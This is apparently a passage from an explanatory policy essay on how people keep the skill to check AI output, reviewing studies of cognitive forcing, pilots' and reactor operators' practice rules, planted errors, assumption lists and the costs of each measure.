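A simpler measure is to have people think before they see the AI's answer. In the best-known test, which predates today's chatbots, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) showed 199 people photos of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75 per cent of meals. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to either make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

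| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Own choice first, wait or click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The obstacles reduced overreliance but did not remove it, and they did not clearly change overall accuracy. The three designs worked about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that making a choice first is better than waiting. People who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. On the full task, which included choosing a good replacement, only people who enjoy hard thinking clearly benefited from the obstacles.

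A later experiment tested something closer to what the official needs. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI system's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before judging the drafts, one group identified the assumptions behind each step of the plan, a second considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither.

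Participants who looked for assumptions accepted flawed drafts least often, but the difference was statistically clear only when compared with the "what if" group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the group that looked for assumptions judged drafts correctly less often than people who did neither exercise. The experiment therefore gives little support for such prompts. Participants also chose the assumptions from options written by a language model instead of coming up with their own.

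Neither experiment tested people afterwards without AI. The best hints about later skill come from studies of games and puzzles. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, people's later ability depended more on how much they had reasoned for themselves while the AI was available than on how often they had asked it for help. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, the people who thought aloud the most went on to do better than even those who had never had AI. But in both studies, people chose how to use the AI.

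### Practice without the AI

American rules already require airline pilots and nuclear reactor operators to keep practising, as Gan and Gan (2026) describe in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. An airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. A reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator if necessary.

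Since 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration has also encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand. In 2016, government auditors found that the agency could not readily determine how often pilots did so.

Some evidence suggests that recent practice helps. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 airline pilots by Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in which recent flying predicted the precision of a manual approach better than total experience did. But the pilots Casner and his colleagues tested had more trouble with navigation than with hand control, and three landings every 90 days need not involve navigating without the computer. A city would make a similar mistake if it had the official write one hydrology report a month by hand but never practice comparing five reports.

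Some people set their own rules for working with AI. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes a cancer clinic where an AI system drafts radiotherapy plans. One doctor makes at least one plan a week without it, and a physicist set up a weekly bet in which colleagues predict the system's plan before running it. The closest guess wins a coffee. The bet costs almost nothing and gives immediate feedback, but it rewards people for matching the AI even when the AI is wrong. Nobody measured whether either habit preserved their skill.

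*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes building such practice into the systems that assign work. These systems would occasionally give people tasks that AI could do more efficiently, solely to maintain their skills. Experts would have to write down the reasons for a judgment or imagine how the decision might fail. Junior staff would get tasks slightly beyond their current ability, with less AI help as they improved. To protect the ability to combine judgments, such a system would have to give the official all the finished reports without a recommendation, not just one more part of the work.

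Mitchell and colleagues make proposals for both the developers of AI agents and the organizations that use them. Developers could have users record their own view before seeing the agent's, or ask them at important moments what assumption their approval depends on. Developers could also let an agent finish a whole unit of work and then show all its changes together. Users would then have a better chance of judging the combined effects than if they approved one action at a time.

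Employers could enforce breaks, rotate staff between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, and require regular work without AI. They could also train people to recognize typical AI errors and notice when their attention is fading. Mitchell and colleagues want employers to stop rewarding people for approving as much as possible, and to bar anyone from giving an approval they would benefit from.

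They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether people catch them. For the official, this could be a conflict between two reports in one file out of twenty, which a colleague reveals as soon as the official has decided. She would then get feedback that a real barrier may not provide for decades. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the results in performance reviews. They have not tested the proposals together.

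No one knows how much practice would be enough. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, simulated a population that relies on AI and found that doing 20 per cent of tasks without it preserved 92 per cent more ability than in their baseline. That figure is relative to a low baseline and is not the share of ability that people kept.

The simulation also rests on weak data. Park and colleagues treat the correlation of −.68 between GPS use and changes in drivers' maze scores as a 30 per cent loss of ability, but a correlation does not measure how much anyone lost. They also treat the share of pilots who failed certain tasks as the share of skill pilots had lost, although nobody had tested those pilots earlier. In the simpler model of an official's career, someone who keeps a fifth of her practice ends up with a fifth of her skill. Neither figure is a sound basis for a rule.

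### Could the tools state their assumptions?

Scoped assistants could make conflicts easier to find by listing the assumptions behind each answer. A useful list would give each assumption's value and source, and how far the value could change before the answer changed. The hydrology assistant might list a barrier height of 4 metres and add that the barrier would hold at 3.8 metres or more. If the cost assistant listed a height of 3.5 metres and the budget covered up to 3.6, no height would be both safe and within budget. If the budget covered up to 3.9 metres, the official could approve a barrier between 3.8 and 3.9 metres high.

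Developers would need a common format. *Intelligent AI Delegation* notes that A2A, a protocol Google introduced for communication between AI agents, has no structured way for agents to agree on the scope of a task before work begins. The paper proposes adding a field for the evidence that will show the task is complete. Developers could add a similar field for assumptions.

Even a good format would miss some problems. One assistant might measure height from the riverbank and another from sea level, so a program would have to detect that the two numbers describe the same thing. An assistant may also leave out an assumption it hasn't identified as one. Comparing the five lists might not reveal that the barrier sends water to the next town, because none of the assistants had to consider that effect.

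If a program compares the lists, the official hands over another step of integration. She no longer practises finding those conflicts, but she still has to decide whether to spend more, accept a lower barrier or give up the project. On balance, using the program is clearly better for the decision.

The city could also protect her skill by having her compare the lists first and then letting the program show what she missed. This would take a few minutes per proposal and give her immediate feedback on an ability the city otherwise never tests. It might not work, since people judging used-car prices mostly ignored a visible conflict between two AI verdicts. But they also had an overall verdict to rely on, while the official would have to find the conflict before getting any answer.

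### What the measures cost

| Measure | Mainly protects | Main cost | Who would pay | Closest evidence on later unaided work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate judgments with a tiebreaker | The decision | A second person in 22–49 per cent of cases | Employer | None |
| Scoring each report first | The decision | Some staff time | Employer | None |
| Committing before seeing advice | The decision, perhaps also the skill | Slower work and less satisfied users | Users, and developers if users leave | People who reasoned more for themselves later did better on puzzles |
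| Regular practice without AI | The skill | Staff time, and possibly worse decisions if the cases are real | Employer, and the public if the cases are real | Pilots with more recent practice flew more precisely by hand |
| Planted conflicts | The skill | Writing the cases, and a risk to staff trust | Employer | None |
| Lists of assumptions | The decision | A common format and more to read | Developers, and their customers | None |

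Practising on old planning files is safer than practising on live decisions, because a mistake harms nobody. Gan and Gan cite evidence from medical education that deliberate practice on simulations can teach specific skills better than ordinary clinical training.

Employers have less reason to pay for practice as AI improves. Gan and Gan illustrate this with a model of an organization that uses an automated checker and decides how much human skill to maintain. With the best checker, the organization catches 99.3 per cent of errors when the checker works, but it stops routine practice, so its people catch only 21.5 per cent when the checker first fails. With a weaker checker, the organization catches 86.8 per cent when the checker works and 75 per cent when it fails. The managers in the model foresee the loss and accept it because practice costs more than it saves.

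The organization with the best checker would have to spend about 15 per cent more to keep enough skill to catch at least half of the errors during any failure. It would also have to start training before the checker fails. If people lose 10 per cent of their skill each period and training takes four periods to have an effect, the organization needs about 37 per cent more skill at the start than the minimum it wants to keep.

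An easier stopgap is for reviewers to flag more cases during a failure, which takes no extra skill. If they accept false alarms in 20 per cent of sound cases instead of 5 per cent, they catch 50.6 per cent of errors instead of 21.5 per cent. The city could likewise send back more proposals while its AI system is down, though this would hurt applicants whose plans were sound.

An employer may also test the value of human skill only after that skill has faded. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) models people working with an AI system that is right 80 per cent of the time. After a period of AI-led work, having people work independently is worth slightly less than letting the AI lead (0.78 against 0.80). After a period of independent work, having them continue independently is worth more (0.85), because they have learned to handle cases the AI gets wrong. A city that first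 runs this comparison after ten years of relying on AI could therefore correctly find that its officials add nothing, without discovering that they used to.

That is an argument for making practice compulsory, at least where mistakes mostly harm people outside the organization. The EU's AI Act requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent people, but Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how those people should stay competent once AI does the routine work. The rules for reactor operators are more specific, requiring both regular practice and a yearly test.
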